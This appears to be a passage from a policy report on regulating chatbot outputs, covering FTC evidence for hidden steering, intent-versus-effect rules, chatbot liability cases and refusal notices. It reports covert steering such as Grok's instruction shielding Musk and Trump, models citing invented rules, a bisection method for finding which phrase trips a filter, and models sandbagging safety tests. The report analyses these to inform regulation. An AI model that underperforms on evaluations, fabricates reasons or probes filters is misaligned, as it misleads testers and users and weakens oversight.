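
| What the FTC would need to establish | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The company had an undisclosed aim | Training guidelines, reward designs, system prompts, internal messages | The model's own explanation of its answer |
| The aim changed the answer | Tests of the same model with and without the instruction or reward | A gap between matched prompts, which could have other causes |
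| Technology was not the limit | The accurate answer, recovered from the same model | A better answer from a competitor's model |
| Consumers expected something else | Surveys, or tests of how people understand the advertising | Figures on how often users check facts |
| The difference mattered to them | Evidence that they would have chosen or acted differently | A few odd answers on subjects they never asked about |

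The FTC can demand documents and testimony, which gives it an advantage over outside researchers in the first three rows. Its current evidence is weakest in the fourth, where it cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed objects that this shows reliance, not what people believe about a model's training. They might trust a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety and tact.

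The advertisements the FTC quotes also suggest that customers do not expect the same thing from every AI company. xAI promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that these are different promises and that customers choose between them.

The February 2025 instruction that shielded Elon Musk and Trump from Grok's criticism would be an easier case than any of the FTC's hypotheticals, because xAI confirmed it and it is hard to reconcile with a promise to seek the truth. But removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers, and xAI could argue that an employee's unapproved edit did not reflect the company's aim. The FTC would also need evidence that the change mattered to customers.

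### Rules about intention and rules about effect

Investigators could avoid some of these problems if the law considered only the outcome. US civil rights law contains both approaches, as Jindia and colleagues explain. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact is a discriminatory effect that may occur without any such intent. Rules on AI outputs differ in the same way:

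| Rule | What it covers | Role of intention |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 | Ideological judgments in language models that federal agencies buy | Developers must not encode them intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
| FTC proposal | Undisclosed steering of outputs | The steering must be a design choice, but its motive is irrelevant |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Either the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour can suffice |
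| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Risks from very large online platforms and search engines | None: companies must assess foreseeable harm, including to free expression |
| Chinese security requirements for generative AI | Refusal rates on test questions | None |

Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, makes ideological neutrality a condition of federal contracts. Vendors can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, advice for users and a way to report bad outputs. These documents would reveal an instruction like the Grok one but not a side effect the developer had never noticed. The three digital rights groups accept that the government may be allowed to set such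 terms for its own purchases but object to similar rules for everyone else.

A rule based on intention can also reward ignorance, because a company that never compares its model's answers about different countries has no internal report showing that it knew of a gap. A rule based on effects gives the company a reason to make the comparison, but someone then has to decide which effects are wrong, and the company may be liable for an accident it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

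The Digital Services Act avoids part of this difficulty by making very large services assess and reduce risks rather than guarantee particular answers. Article 17 requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content a user has posted. It was not written for a chatbot's refusal to generate something, so it would not ordinarily entitle the student to an explanation.

China's rules deal with refusals directly. Regulations that took effect in August 2023 require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and require providers to improve its accuracy. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies must prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. The test measures only outputs, so a model can pass because of tuning, a filter or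 inability. The limit on unnecessary refusals discourages companies from making a model refuse everything political.

Courts and tribunals have had to assign responsibility for chatbots' false statements without special rules. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt didn't have to prove whether a bad model, old data or an instruction had caused the error.

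The American case *Walters v. OpenAI* ended differently. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The court's reasons included the company's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and the lack of proof of negligence. The journalist who received the false answer had not believed it, whereas Moffatt had bought tickets based on the answer he received. Disclosure and reasonable care can therefore affect liability even when everyone agrees that the answer was false and unintended.

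### Telling users why a chatbot refused

The Oversight Board proposes that companies give users a clear notice when the law, company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands at every stage, from training to release, and to look for restrictive speech norms that their models have learned unintentionally.

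Social media is the precedent for this kind of disclosure. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began in 2024 to tell users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. When a company removes a post, it has a record of the decision. It also has one when a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, and OpenAI's "cyber_policy" code shows that a company can report such a block. But when the model itself generates a refusal, there is no record of which training example or rule produced it.

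Letting the model write its own notices would make matters worse, because models sometimes cite inconsistent or invented rules, and an official-looking label would make those rules seem more credible.

Even a fairly accurate classifier would mislabel many refusals. Suppose that government restrictions cause 50 of 1,000 refusals, and a classifier is right 90% of the time for both these and the other 950. It would correctly label 45 refusals as government-related and wrongly label 95 others. Only about 32% of its notices about governments would be true:

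45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

The false notices would turn accidents into apparent censorship, which is the mistake that critics made about Meta AI's denials.

Notices can also help people get around safeguards. Suppose one phrase among 64 in a long request triggers a filter. Someone who removes half of the remaining phrases at a time can identify it in six attempts, provided each result shows whether the filter reacted. An ordinary visible refusal already reveals much of this information, so a notice adds most where the model and the filter would otherwise refuse in the same words. A notice that names the exact rule reveals more. A company may also have security reasons to stay silent, for example if a notice would reveal a confidential investigation or if a government forbids the company to disclose its demand.

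A less ambitious notice could avoid some of these drawbacks. It would state that a filter had stopped the answer, that the operator's instructions excluded the subject, or that the model had declined for an unknown reason. The first two statements would come from the software's records, not from the model. The student would then at least know whether to try another chatbot. The notice would not reveal government pressure during training, but the Board's proposal of regular public reports is better suited to that.

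### Low scores in safety tests

A wrong diagnosis in a safety test may harm people who never used the model. Developers and governments test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and a low score can count in favour of releasing it. If the model could have done better but refused, or was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the testers may clear a dangerous model.

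Claude Fable 5 scored almost 38 points lower on GPQA Diamond when refusals counted as failures than when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Someone who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate what Fable 5 knows.

How reassuring a low score should be depends on how often a capable model would get one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous skill, and h the chance that a model with the skill scores low anyway. If models without the skill always score low, then

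P(skill | low score) = p × h ÷ (p × h + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. With thorough elicitation, h might be 10%, and a low score would then reduce the probability of the skill to about 2%. If h is 90% because the model usually refuses or holds back, the same score reduces the probability only to about 18%, so the second test provides almost no evidence of safety.

If a company offers a model only through its own app and its filters work, a reliable refusal reduces the danger. The same refusal offers little protection once the company publishes the model's parameters, because outsiders can then remove the tendency to refuse. A decision to publish them should therefore rest on what the model can do after testers have seriously tried to bring out its abilities, while a decision about the app can also take safeguards into account.

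The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, reflects this concern. Developers of the most advanced models who follow it must use testing methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. Counting how often the finished chatbot refuses dangerous questions would not be enough.

Too much suspicion also does harm. In the auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, the investigators suspected all three honest models in the first round. A regulator that treated every disappointing score as sandbagging would delay harmless models, and developers can't easily prove that a skill is absent. A practical compromise is to publish the elicitation attempts alongside the score, including the number of refusals, whether the safeguards were on, and what fine-tuning the testers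 tried. If the model later proved dangerous, that record would also help establish whether the testers missed something they could have found.
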